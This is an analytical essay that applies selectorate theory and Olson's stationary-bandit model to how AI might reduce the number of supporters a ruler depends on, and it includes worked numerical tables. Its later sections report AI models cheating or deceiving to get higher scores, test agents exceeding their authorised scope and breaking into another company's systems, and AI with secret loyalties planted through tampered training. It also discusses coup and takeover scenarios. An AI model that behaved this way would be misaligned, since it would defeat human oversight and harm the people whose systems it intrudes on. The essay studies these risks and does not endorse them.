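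Selectorate theorists can reasonably reply that, in a democracy with a secret ballot, a president cannot close a hospital to people who voted against her because she doesn't know who they are. She can favour districts, occupations or ethnic groups, but those include some of her opponents and leave out some of her supporters. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that leaders provide club goods where people vote in blocs, so the remaining disagreement is partly about how often leaders can identify their supporters.

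The national data do not settle this because they don't show who benefited. Melnick and colleagues count education and health care as public goods, though governments can restrict access to both. In Clarke and Stone's corrected results, life expectancy was about 2.7 years higher at the top of the coalition scale than at the bottom. The average would be the same if everyone gained 2.7 years or if half the population gained 5.4 and the other half nothing. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare supporters with non-supporters in the same country.

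### The stationary bandit

In the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of China, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asks why anyone would prefer a thief who stays to one who leaves.

Olson argues that a "stationary bandit" gains from his victims' prosperity. A roving bandit takes everything because the next gang would take whatever he left. A bandit who holds a territory can collect every year, so he takes only part of what people produce and protects them from other thieves. He also pays for public goods when they raise taxable income enough for the extra tax to cover their cost. Olson calls the bandit's stake in the country's output an "encompassing interest".

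Suppose that an autocrat collects one-third of national income in taxes. He gets a third of any increase, so he spends on public goods until the last dollar spent raises national income by only $3. As an invented example, suppose that spending G million dollars on roads and courts raises national income by 60√G million. The autocrat spends $100 million and income rises by $600 million, of which he collects $200 million and his subjects keep $400 million. He would spend $900 million if he wanted to make the country as rich as possible.

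This calculation does not depend on the number of supporters. Even an autocrat who needed nobody's support would spend the $100 million, because he would double his money. This is an exception to the idea that rulers provide public goods only for those who keep them in power, although the amount is a ninth of what would be best for the country.

Olson's majority does better than his autocrat because its members also earn wages and profits. If the majority controlled the same taxes and earned another third of national income in the market, it would have a two-thirds stake in national income and would spend $400 million in this example.

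The majority would also want lower taxes than the autocrat. At the rate that brings in the most revenue, the last dollar of tax costs the economy $3. The autocrat bears a third of that loss, so he just breaks even, but the majority loses $2 to gain $1 because its market income falls too. McGuire and Olson (1996) prove more generally, in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, that a self-interested majority with market earnings redistributes less to itself than an autocrat does. If its share of those earnings is large enough, it redistributes nothing.

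Selectorate theory ranks governments similarly, but for a different reason. Olson's majority governs better because of its members' income rather than their number. A dozen landowners who earned a third of the country's income would have the same two-thirds stake. They might neglect schooling if their estates did not need educated workers, but they would want good ports. That supports Hanson and Gallagher's view that who belongs to a small coalition can matter more than its size.

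### Why secure rulers can leave their countries poor

Olson's argument requires the autocrat to expect a long time in office. Suppose a factory is worth $100 million and yields $8 million a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last five years would collect only $40 million by taxing it, so he gains more by seizing it. If he expects to last twenty years, he gains more by taxing it. Olson concludes that autocracies will rarely perform well for more than a generation, since nobody can be sure who will succeed the ruler.

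Melnick and colleagues find that public goods decline slightly the longer a leader has ruled, which seems to conflict with Olson's theory. But his theory concerns the years a ruler still expects to have, whereas the study measures years already served, and a dictator in his thirtieth year may have few left. Both effects could also operate together, because security could make a ruler more willing to invest in the economy but less generous to supporters who can no longer threaten her.

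Long-lived dictators with failing economies are a greater problem for Olson's theory. Debs (2010) points out in *Economic theories of dictatorship* that Olson treats the length of a ruler's tenure as independent of his policies, and argues that a dictator may survive because his economy does badly. The dictator has to delegate economic decisions to officials, and an official who succeeds becomes an obvious replacement. He can prevent this by giving officials short, uncertain postings in different places, as rulers did in Mughal India, the Ottoman Empire and Mobutu's Zaire, but officials then have little reason to develop the places they govern.

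In another of Debs's models, a dictator benefits from wasting money himself. If he governs well, only a very capable insider would expect to gain by replacing him, so trying to do so is a sign of ability. If he governs badly, every insider wants his job, and the public cannot tell who would govern better. He may value his safety more than the taxes lost through waste.

In Debs's models, dictators promote growth when they are militarily very strong or very weak, but not in between. He finds this pattern in Mughal India. The economy flourished under Akbar, who ruled from 1556 to 1605 and greatly expanded the empire, and decayed under Aurangzeb, who fought costly wars until his death in 1707. It seems to have done fairly well again under the even weaker emperors who followed. One empire is weak evidence, especially since the European presence was growing at the same time. Still, the models show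 that a ruler can depend on taxes and yet prefer a poor country to a rich one that might replace him.

### Taxed work in selectorate theory

*The Logic of Political Survival* extends the basic model by letting leaders choose the tax rate and residents choose how much to work. Leaders with small coalitions tax heavily, and people work less because they keep less of what they earn. Olson's autocrat also sets high taxes, so the two accounts agree more than their language suggests. But selectorate theorists also have to explain how a leader outbids a challenger, whereas Olson considers only his autocrat's own income.

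Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, keep the tax rate fixed and let public goods raise productivity. This makes it easy to see how the need for people's work changes the leader's decision. In the notation used earlier, their condition for her spending becomes

V_x / (p − Nτf′(x)) = V_g / W

N is the number of residents, τ is the tax rate and f(x) is what each resident produces when the leader provides x units of public goods. One more unit raises each resident's output by f′(x) and so brings in Nτf′(x) in tax. If the unit's price is p, its net cost is p − Nτf′(x), so the leader acts as if it cost less than p. Some public goods may cost her nothing, because they bring in as much tax as she spends on them.

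The table below uses the parameters of the article's numerical example, which has 10,000 residents, all in the selectorate, and a tax rate of 50 per cent. Public goods cost 200 per unit, output per resident is √x, and δ is 0.5. In the rows for taxed work, 1,000 of the revenue comes from other sources, as in the article. The labour-free rows, added here for comparison, give the leader the same total revenue from a source such as oil that does not depend on the population's work. The table does not yet include a threat of revolt.

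| Coalition | Source of revenue | Total revenue | Public goods | Surplus kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Mostly taxed work | 70,600 | 194 units | 34% |
| 10 | Labour-free | 70,600 | 4 units | 74% |
| 1,000 | Mostly taxed work | 113,900 | 510 units | 7% |
| 1,000 | Labour-free | 113,900 | 359 units | 24% |

The leader with ten supporters spends more than half her revenue on public goods when it comes from taxing work, but only about 1 per cent when it comes from sources that need no labour. The source matters much less to the leader with 1,000 supporters, because those supporters would demand public goods anyway.

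The size of the effect depends on how much public goods raise output, and in the example they raise it a lot. The table also treats all public goods alike. A ruler who needed miners might pay for a railway and a clinic near the mine but see no use for a free press.

### Buying off a revolt or preventing it

Public goods can also help people organise against their ruler. A resident who wants to join a demonstration in the next town, for example, needs to hear about it and have a way to get there. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the term "coordination goods" for public goods that make organising easier, such as freedom of assembly, a free press and open government.

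Their 2008 model adds a revolutionary leader to the usual contest. He promises to replace the system with a democratic one in which the winning coalition is half the population, though he may not mean it. If the ruler beats her ordinary challenger, residents decide whether to rebel. Rebellion has a downside for everyone who takes part, and it is more likely to succeed where the ruler has provided more public goods.

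In the numerical example, revolt is a credible threat only when the ruler has between 39 and 662 essential supporters. With fewer than 39, people would welcome a change of system but have too few public goods to organise. They can organise when there are more than 662, but they are too satisfied to want to.

A ruler facing the threat of rebellion can expand public goods until people no longer want to rebel, or cut them until a rebellion would probably fail. With up to 494 supporters, she does better to cut them. A ruler with 300 supporters, for example, would provide about 384 units if nobody could rebel, but provides only 233 when people can. With 600 supporters, the threat leads her to raise provision slightly, from about 458 units to 465. Fear of revolt can therefore make a small-coalition government worse for the public.

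The number of supporters affects this choice because a ruler who cuts public goods has to compensate supporters with private ones, which becomes expensive when there are many of them. The cuts also make supporters more loyal, since they would lose their private goods if they defected.

But suppressing freedoms also shrinks the economy, because people who cannot travel, meet or exchange information freely find it harder to do business. This reduces the income of a ruler who lives on taxes much more than that of one who lives on oil or foreign aid. Oil and aid also give ordinary people more reason to rebel, because a democratic government would spend much of the money on them. The model therefore predicts that small-coalition rulers with oil or aid face more danger of revolt and are more likely to respond by restricting freedoms.

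### What happened in countries with oil and aid?

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this with data on 108 countries from 1972 to 1994. Their index of core public goods combines civil liberties, radios per person, the number of general strikes (as a sign of free assembly) and whether the government reported its tax revenue. They took a five-year rise in demonstrations, riots, strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions as a sign of growing revolutionary threat, then looked at public goods five years later.

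Where unrest had risen and the coalition had the lowest score on the five-step index, extra oil exports or aid worth 10 per cent of national income predicted a fall in core public goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation. In countries with the largest coalitions, oil and aid made no significant difference. This pattern fits the theory, and it held when the researchers replaced the index with civil liberties alone.

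The results fit the theory less well in countries where unrest was falling. The theory predicts little effect there, because the ruler faces no new threat. Aid had almost no effect, but the coefficient for oil in the smallest coalitions was −0.014 per percentage point of national income, compared with −0.010 when unrest was rising. Both oil coefficients were statistically significant, so rulers with oil seem to have restricted freedoms whether or not unrest was growing.

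One explanation is that the measure of threat is poor. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call it "primitive", and a ruler who has already frightened everyone into silence would appear to face no threat. General strikes also count as a sign of both threat and free assembly. If strikes surge and then return to normal, the index may record a loss of freedom even if the government has done nothing.

The results for institutions cover 134 countries from 1962 to 1999. Among small-coalition governments facing rising unrest, extra oil exports worth 10 per cent of national income predicted a fall of about 0.02 in the coalition score over five years. The score moves in steps of 0.25, so this is equivalent to about one country in twelve dropping one step. Such a small change could matter if it continued for decades, but the data do not show that it would.

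When unrest was rising, foreign aid made governments more democratic if their coalition score was already above about 0.30. Below that, aid appeared to make them less democratic, though this effect was not statistically significant when measured with the coalition index. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite Chad as a government that relied on oil or aid and concentrated power under pressure. It changed the law in 2005 to allow the president a third term. Peru and Bulgaria faced similar threats without much oil or aid and became more democratic.

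These comparisons cannot rule out other differences between countries with and without oil. Debs notes that Australia, Canada and Norway have plenty of natural resources and stable democracies. He cites the political scientist Thad Dunning, who argues that resource money can even help democracy, because the rich have less to fear from democracy if the poor can benefit from oil instead of taxing the rich. In Dunning's account, the harmful effect on democracy grows as resources become a larger share of the national economy.

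### Which restrains a small-coalition ruler more, work or revolt?

A ruler who depends on few supporters may still treat the public well because she needs people to work or fears they will revolt. The evidence on oil and aid supports both explanations to some extent, because revenue that doesn't depend on their work reduces her need for workers and also makes it cheaper for her to prevent a revolt by restricting freedoms.

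Health data could help show whether a ruler with oil neglects people because she does not need their work or mainly because she wants to stop them organising. If she does not need their work, she should neglect their health as well as their freedom. If she mainly wants to stop them organising, she can leave the clinics open, since healthy people are not much better at organising than sick ones. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report in a footnote that health measures depended much less on oil and aid than the core public goods did. This points towards fear of revolt, but oil also makes clinics easier to afford, which could hide a ruler's weaker interest in keeping workers healthy.

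But the effect of oil where unrest was falling suggests that rulers with oil restrict freedoms even without a new threat. Debs also cites research by Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski on dictatorships from 1946 to 1996. They argue that dictators in resource-rich countries need less cooperation from society, and find that such dictators are less likely to let opposition parties into a legislature. This is good evidence that a ruler's need for cooperation affects how much power she shares, but it does not show how much she spends on schools or hospitals.

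Revolt is a real danger to these rulers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that revolutionary threats made non-democratic leaders more likely to lose office. Leaders with aid or natural resources, who depend least on their people's work, were best able to avoid such threats and to survive them.

A ruler who fears revolt may also fear her own insiders, and that second fear gives her a reason to shrink the coalition instead. In later work on institutional change, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that when both risks are high, leaders have to gamble on which is worse, and institutions become volatile without moving clearly towards democracy or autocracy.

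When the coalition is small enough, the threat of revolt no longer restrains the ruler, but her need for tax revenue still does. In the 2008 example, a ruler with fewer than 39 essential supporters faces no credible revolt, because people have too few public goods to organise one. She would still provide more than 156 units of public goods, because each unit up to that point brings in more tax than it costs. If her revenue no longer depended on people's work, she would also lose this reason to provide them.

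## How could AI reduce the number of people a ruler must satisfy?

AI could reduce the number of people a ruler must satisfy if it did work she now depends on them to do. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and informants, and any of these people can refuse an order or help a rival. Nobody has yet shown that AI has shrunk a government's winning coalition, so this argument is an inference from a contested theory.

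### What supporters supply

In a 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that AI offers autocrats two ways to depend less on their subordinates. An autocrat can use AI to help watch subordinates (monitoring) or to do their jobs (substitution). The table applies this distinction to four things every ruler needs from other people.

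| What the ruler needs | Who supplies it now | Substitution | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Soldiers, police and their commanders | Armed drones and robots under central control | Searching officers' messages and movements for signs of a plot |
| Administration | Officials, judges and tax inspectors | AI agents that handle applications, audits and payments | Comparing officials' records to find theft or neglect |
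| Information | Informants, analysts, censors and broadcasters | Automated surveillance, censorship and propaganda | Checking analysts' reports against the raw data |
| Revenue | Workers and the firms that employ them | Automated production that the ruler can own or tax | Finding undeclared income |

Surveillance shows how much labour AI might save. According to *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026), the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, eventually had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of about 16 million, or roughly one watcher for every 60 people. Software could read messages and listen to conversations on a larger scale for much less money, without relying on neighbours to inform.

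Propaganda needs willing people too. Shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova, a Russian state television employee, walked onto a live news broadcast with an anti-war sign. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state broadcaster RT, has since said that some of its presenters are AI-generated. The advantages she listed included that they need no salary and that nobody will arrest them.

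AI could also ease the loyalty-competence trade-off in administration. A talented general wins wars but could lead a coup, so rulers often prefer mediocre subordinates who pose no threat. Gehlbach, a co-author of *The Personalist Penalty*, says the first model of this problem was Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's "Dictators and Their Viziers". If AI could plan a campaign or run a treasury, a ruler could have competent government without promoting anyone dangerous. The basic selectorate model leaves out the motive to avoid talented subordinates because it gives every supporter the same weight.

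Officials can also restrain a ruler without joining a coup, by interpreting a harsh order leniently or taking months to carry it out. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider what might happen if governments automated this discretion using artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They warn of a "despotic Leviathan", a state with too much power over its citizens, but also of a state that loses its legitimacy to private groups with powerful AI of their own. A ruler therefore cannot assume that the technology will favour her.

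### An AI workforce loyal to a few leaders

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take substitution much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They point out that even dictators have needed many people to cooperate, since armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. If AI could do all these jobs, a few leaders could have a workforce that followed only their orders. The AI systems would be loyal only in the sense that developers had trained or instructed them to obey particular people.

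80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports a common belief that, within a decade, the leading AI projects will be able to run millions of systems that surpass human abilities and think many times faster. A ruler could rely on an AI workforce of that size and still have a small coalition. A million soldiers can each decide whether to fire on a crowd, but a million copies of one model would probably all respond to the order in much the same way. The ruler would need the support of whoever controlled the model, and perhaps nobody else in the army.

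Davidson and colleagues also describe AI systems with secret loyalties, which might appear to serve the government while following the instructions of someone who had tampered with their training. A ruler who replaced her generals with such a system would depend on that person without knowing it. In selectorate terms, AI could also help the challenger, because Davidson and colleagues think a small group with exclusive access to powerful AI could use it to seize power from a government.

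These arguments concern AI systems far more capable than the ones governments are known to use. According to them, W, the size of the winning coalition, could fall a long way only if AI replaced people who can bring the ruler down, including those with weapons.

### Three effects that AI could have on a ruler's dependence

With AI, a ruler might need fewer supporters, find it easier to replace the ones she has, or depend less on the public. Discussions of AI and dictatorship often combine these three effects, but each could happen without the others.

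Automation lowers W only if it removes people whose support the ruler needs. In the earlier example of seven generals ruling jointly, W was 204, because the government needed four generals and each of them needed 51 of his 100 officers. If drones and planning software let each general run his corps with 20 officers, and he needed the support of 11, W would fall to 44. But if the army automated only its payroll office, it could dismiss thousands of clerks and W would still be 204.

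**Easier replacement.** AI could also increase the number of people who can do an essential job. Special skill is one of the usual criteria for belonging to the selectorate, and it matters less if anyone can do the work with an AI assistant. Suppose a ruler needs ten ministers and only 20 people have the expertise. Ten supporters then cost her about $34 million of her $1 billion annual revenue, as they did the junta's leader earlier. If AI lets 2,000 people do the work, the cost falls to about $10 million. W is still ten, but W/S has fallen from a half to one in 200, which strengthens the loyalty norm.

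AI could make a ruler less dependent on the public. Automated production could provide revenue without labour, much as oil does, and surveillance could make a revolt less likely. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. They expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have less reason to look after its citizens.

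This last effect does not change W by itself. A democracy with a fully automated economy could still hold elections, and its leaders would still need millions of votes. Kulveit and colleagues fear, however, that the companies replacing workers would gain influence over policy and public opinion along with economic power. In that case W might shrink later, after people had lost their economic importance.

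### How monitoring makes supporters cheaper

Monitoring can save a ruler money even if W and S stay the same. Suppose she catches a defector with probability d before the challenger takes over, and anyone she catches gets nothing from then on. The value of defecting in the earlier condition is then multiplied by 1 − d.

The ruler with 1,000 supporters in a selectorate of a million had to spend 3.3 per cent of her revenue to stay in power. If d is 0.5, she needs to spend only about 0.4 per cent. Her yearly spending falls from $33 million to about $4 million, although she still needs all 1,000 supporters.

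A ruler may find it easier to watch her own supporters than the whole country. Suppose 1,600 people in a population of 16 million are organising against her, and a surveillance system catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 1,440 real opponents and about 160,000 innocent people, and somebody would have to tell them apart. If ten of her 1,000 supporters were plotting, the same system would catch nine of them and wrongly flag only about ten others.

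Setting a predictive system to flag fewer people would reduce false alarms but miss more opponents. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that every ruler who uses such a system faces this tradeoff. Too many false alarms create a backlash among people who have done nothing. The article calls the resulting cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash" and gives China as its example.

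False alarms among supporters could also hurt the ruler. If loyal coalition members think a software error might send them to prison, their places are worth less to them, and a challenger can win them over with a smaller offer. Plotters might also learn to avoid telephones and meet in person. The fall from $33 million to $4 million is therefore closer to a best case for the ruler than a typical result.

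Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that surveillance has given autocrats unprecedented powers but that "seeing is not enforcing". The people who carry out coercion can still shirk, defect or disobey. On this view, monitoring alone cannot bring W close to zero, because the ruler still needs enough police and soldiers to act on what the system finds.

### What have governments done so far?

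For years, China has used AI to watch its own officials. Its Zero Trust system cross-referenced more than 150 government databases to look for embezzlement, nepotism and other misconduct. Chen reported in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* that it had helped catch 8,721 officials, although the authorities had restricted it to 30 counties and cities. Officials resisted it, and by 2019 some local governments had begun to abandon it.

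The rollback suggests that local officials had some power over the system that monitored them. This fits the argument that rulers cannot easily discipline people whose cooperation they need. But it doesn't show that these officials belonged to the winning coalition, since bureaucrats can obstruct a project without being able to bring down a government. The system also had practical faults. A researcher quoted in Futurism's *Did it work too well?* said that it was usually right but poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions, so a person had to work closely with it.

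The figure of 8,721 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many honest officials the system flagged or how many dishonest ones it missed. Fighting corruption may benefit the public, but it could also strengthen the ruler, because she can punish disloyal officials for offences that she ignores in loyal ones. Permission to steal then becomes a private good that she can withdraw from any official.

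China continued to pursue the idea. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes guidelines for using AI to find misconduct in public contracts. It also reports that investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state assets, in January 2025 after AI flagged several tenders, and found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes. This is a concrete result, but the account comes from the state broadcaster, which had little reason to show the system's failures. Yang's (2026) *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* reports that the Communist Party's anti-corruption commission promised in January 2026 to make more use of big data and AI. This was a statement of policy and included no results.

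The evidence that governments use AI against the public is firmer. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, says that facial recognition and movement tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities combine biometric and telephone data with AI risk scores to control the Uyghur population. Page cites a study of government purchases in China which found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition. This evidence mainly concerns rulers' fear of revolt, and does not show that Chinese leaders need fewer people to keep them in office.

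The evidence from Russia is mostly officials' claims. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, says that AI has helped his staff search huge amounts of video and identify hundreds of suspects. In 2025 the country's digital development minister told a Moscow forum that AI could replace half of all officials, or slightly more, but Russia has not done this.

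The United Arab Emirates made the most ambitious announcement. In 2026 its prime minister said that autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, would run half of federal government operations within two years. Whether the government meets this target won't be known until 2028.

Even success would not necessarily shrink the winning coalition. The Emirates are hereditary monarchies, and an ordinary federal official who processes licences is unlikely to be among the people whose support keeps a ruling family in power. AI agents could do that official's job without changing the size of the coalition. To show that it had shrunk, we would need evidence of rulers staying in power without commanders, relatives or security chiefs whose support they previously needed.

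### Engineers, chip suppliers and model developers

AI systems need people to build, repair and update them, and these people may become essential supporters. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes chose their successors. A ruler who lacks the technical knowledge to check her engineers' work may not notice if they delay a warning or alter what a surveillance system flags. The engineers could help a challenger by doing their jobs badly for a few hours.

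In the monitoring example, catching half of all defectors saved the ruler about $29 million a year. If her engineers joined the plot, the chance of catching anyone might fall to zero. They could therefore ask for a large part of that saving in return for their loyalty.

How much a ruler saves by needing fewer supporters also depends on how easily she can replace the ones she still needs. Suppose AI lets the ruler with 1,000 supporters manage with ten engineers. If a million people could do the engineers' work, her yearly spending would fall from $33 million to about $10 million. If only 20 people could, she would spend about $34 million. Each engineer would then get about $3.3 million a year, compared with about $16,600 for each of the old supporters. The ruler would save nothing from having a coalition a hundred times smaller, and the public would still lose most of what she used to spend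 on the public.

Governments already make concessions to keep technology workers. When these workers started leaving Russia after February 2022, the government exempted their firms from taxes, subsidised their mortgages and let them defer conscription. It later spared IT workers from mobilisation. A government cannot know in advance which engineers it will need, so it may have to look after the whole profession. In selectorate terms, the profession receives a club good, which can benefit many more people than the winning coalition contains.

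Few governments can build the most advanced AI without outside help. Most have to buy the chips from foreign suppliers such as the American company Nvidia. Chinese authorities also rely on private companies. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) names DeepSeek, a model from a private Chinese developer, as one of the main tools in the campaign against corrupt officials.

Chip suppliers and model developers have different kinds of power over a ruler. Chips keep working after delivery, so a supplier mostly controls whether the ruler can expand or replace her systems. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off access immediately. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. The American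 companies OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the Emirates' largest AI data centre.

A ruler who fears her own circle may prefer to depend on foreigners. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard, whose members came from abroad and had no relatives in rival court factions. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion meant to put down internal revolts. A foreign AI company is similarly unlikely to join a palace plot. But it has to obey its own government, which could influence the ruler's policies by threatening to cut off the AI.

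Selectorate theory does not easily account for suppliers of this kind. Nvidia has no say in choosing the ruler of the Emirates, so it isn't in the selectorate and, by definition, cannot be in the winning coalition. Yet a ruler might lose power without its products. Counting only people inside the country when measuring W could therefore make an automated government look more independent than it was.

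### What if the AI systems do not obey?

Replacing people with AI reduces a ruler's dependence on them only if the AI systems do what she wants. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or deceive people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing exceeded their authorised scope and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

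A ruler can usually keep a general's support with private goods such as money or a share of power, but these would not fix a training fault that made an AI system disobey her. If she had replaced her whole army with copies of one model, the copies might also all fail together.

Some rulers may still automate too quickly because they overestimate their control. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks China may be making this mistake, according to GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*. A cautious ruler would keep some human commanders in case the systems failed, and would then have to keep those commanders loyal.

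### How likely is control by fewer than 25 people?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous author that Forethought's newsletter carried in November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

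Someone who saw only a 50 per cent chance of both assumptions coming true would put the risk from these scenarios lower, at about 12 per cent. Christiano warns of a different possibility, that the systems escape human control. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50 per cent if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

The author reached the 23 per cent figure by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. Scenarios involving a head of government make up more than half of the total. The two most likely scenarios are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI and that an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Scenarios involving only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent. This share is smaller mainly because a government can see a company becoming too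 powerful and has the means to stop it.

The estimate also counts rulers, whereas W counts the people whose support rulers need. Twenty people could control the future together and still depend on thousands of engineers. In selectorate theory, they would then be leaders with a coalition of thousands. The two numbers would be close only if AI did nearly all the work and the 20 had to satisfy only one another.

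Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* questions precise-looking probabilities for AI catastrophes, though it does not discuss this one. It recommends examining the routes to disaster and the assumptions behind the numbers. By that standard, the list of routes in nonplus's post is more useful than the total probability, because readers can reject one route without accepting or dismissing the whole estimate.

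In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) agrees that concentrated power is the greatest risk but thinks competition can prevent it. If several companies sell advanced AI and others release models that anyone can run, no single company can monopolise the technology. Citizens could also use AI. Page describes a Brazilian project whose software, Rosie, searches politicians' expense claims and publishes the suspicious ones.

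But competition among suppliers could also help a ruler. If she can buy similar systems from five companies, none of them is essential, and each has to accept less for its support. Naam's argument therefore applies better to a company that wants to seize power than to a government that already has it, unless the public can use AI to resist the government about as effectively as the government can use it to control them.

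## What does the theory predict if almost no supporters are needed?

Selectorate theory predicts that a ruler who needs almost no supporters will spend almost nothing on the public and keep nearly all the revenue. If she needs no supporters at all, the theory no longer predicts her policies, because it derives them from her need to keep supporters. The calculations below extend the earlier illustration to very small coalitions. They assume that revenue doesn't depend on the public's labour, as with income from automated firms, which removes Olson's reason for investing in the public. They also assume no threat of revolt.

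### From half a million supporters to one

The table uses the same hypothetical values as before: a selectorate of 1,000,000, public goods at $1,000 per unit, δ of 0.9 and annual revenue of $1 billion. The last column gives the increase in revenue needed to return spending on public goods to the level in the top row.

| Winning coalition (W) | Share of revenue spent | Spending on public goods | Kept surplus | Revenue increase needed |
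|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 98% | $980 million | $18 million | None |
| 100 | 1.2% | $1.1 million | $988 million | 910-fold |
| 10 | 1.0% | $101,000 | $990 million | 9,700-fold |
| 1 | 1.0% | $10,000 | $990 million | 98,000-fold |

Shrinking the coalition from 500,000 to ten cuts spending on public goods from 98 per cent of revenue to about 0.01 per cent. A richer ruler with ten supporters would spend more on public goods, but revenue would have to grow from $1 billion to about $9.7 trillion to restore the original level of spending. At 3 per cent a year, that would take about 310 years. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Even if revenue also grew as much every ten years as it otherwise would in a century, restoring that spending would take about 31 years.

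The ruler's total spending hardly changes when the number of supporters she needs falls from 100 to one, because each remaining supporter becomes more expensive. A challenger who needs only one person can offer him the entire $1 billion, so the ruler has to pay him about $10 million a year. In the illustration, he values that yearly income as much as getting $1 billion now and almost nothing afterwards. If he were less patient, with a δ of 0.5, she would have to spend 25 per cent of her revenue on him.

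The ruler's 99 per cent surplus also depends on how many people could replace her only supporter. If just one other person could (S = 2), he would cost her about $33 million a year. If nobody could (S = 1), he would have no reason to fear exclusion, and she would have to spend the whole $1 billion to keep him. If only one engineer could run a ruler's automated army, that ruler might therefore keep less money than one who relies on a thousand replaceable officers.

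### What happens at zero?

In the 2002 model, a leader can fall only if fewer than W members of her coalition choose her. A ruler with W = 0 cannot fall, because she cannot have fewer than zero supporters. She no longer has to spend the $10 million on her last supporter or the $10,000 on the public. On a strict reading of the model she would spend nothing, but the model does not cover what she does with the money she keeps.

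The theory was not built for this case. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) restates the 2003 model with the condition N ≥ S ≥ W ≥ L, where N is the number of residents and L is the leader, so a single leader needs at least one essential supporter. In *The Dictator's Handbook*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write that no leader has absolute power, and give Louis XIV as an example. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because autonomous systems could turn against them and automation could leave many citizens redundant and angry. If so, W might never get close to zero.

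But a ruler might not have to reward her supporters even if she still needed a few. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that when personal affinities are strong enough, a leader can keep her coalition without giving it anything. They assume affinities are small, which is reasonable for a coalition of thousands but much less so for a coalition of three, who might be the ruler's brother and two oldest friends. An AI system that reliably obeyed her would have the same effect as an extremely devoted supporter, since no challenger could win it over with a better offer.

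### Could cheaper public goods make up for a small coalition?

How a leader divides her spending depends on the size of her coalition relative to p, the price of public goods. If AI made public goods much cheaper, even a ruler with only ten supporters might keep them happy best by providing public goods. In the next table, W stays at ten and S at 1,000,000, and only the price changes.

| Price per unit | Share of revenue spent | Public share of spending | Units of public goods | Kept surplus |
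|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 101 | $990 million |
| $100 | 1.2% | 9% | 11,000 | $988 million |
| $10 | 3.3% | 50% | 1.7 million | $967 million |
| $1 | 30% | 91% | 275 million | $697 million |

At $1 per unit, the public receives about 280 times as many units as the leader with 500,000 supporters provided at the old price. This is an exception to the prediction that small coalitions leave the public with very little. A leader with 500,000 supporters would provide nearly four times as much again at the new price, but people who compared their lives with the past might still feel much better off.

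When the price of public goods falls from $1,000 to $1, the ruler spends more in total because cheap public goods weaken the loyalty norm by leaving outsiders 91 per cent as well off as insiders. Her surplus therefore falls by about $292 million a year.

If serving only her ten supporters cost slightly less than $1 per unit, the public would get nothing, as in the earlier example of club goods, and her spending would fall back to 1 per cent of revenue. An AI medical service uses computing power for every patient, so it would probably be cheaper to run for ten people than for a million. A published cure or a weather forecast costs almost nothing to share, and restricting it might cost more than giving it away.

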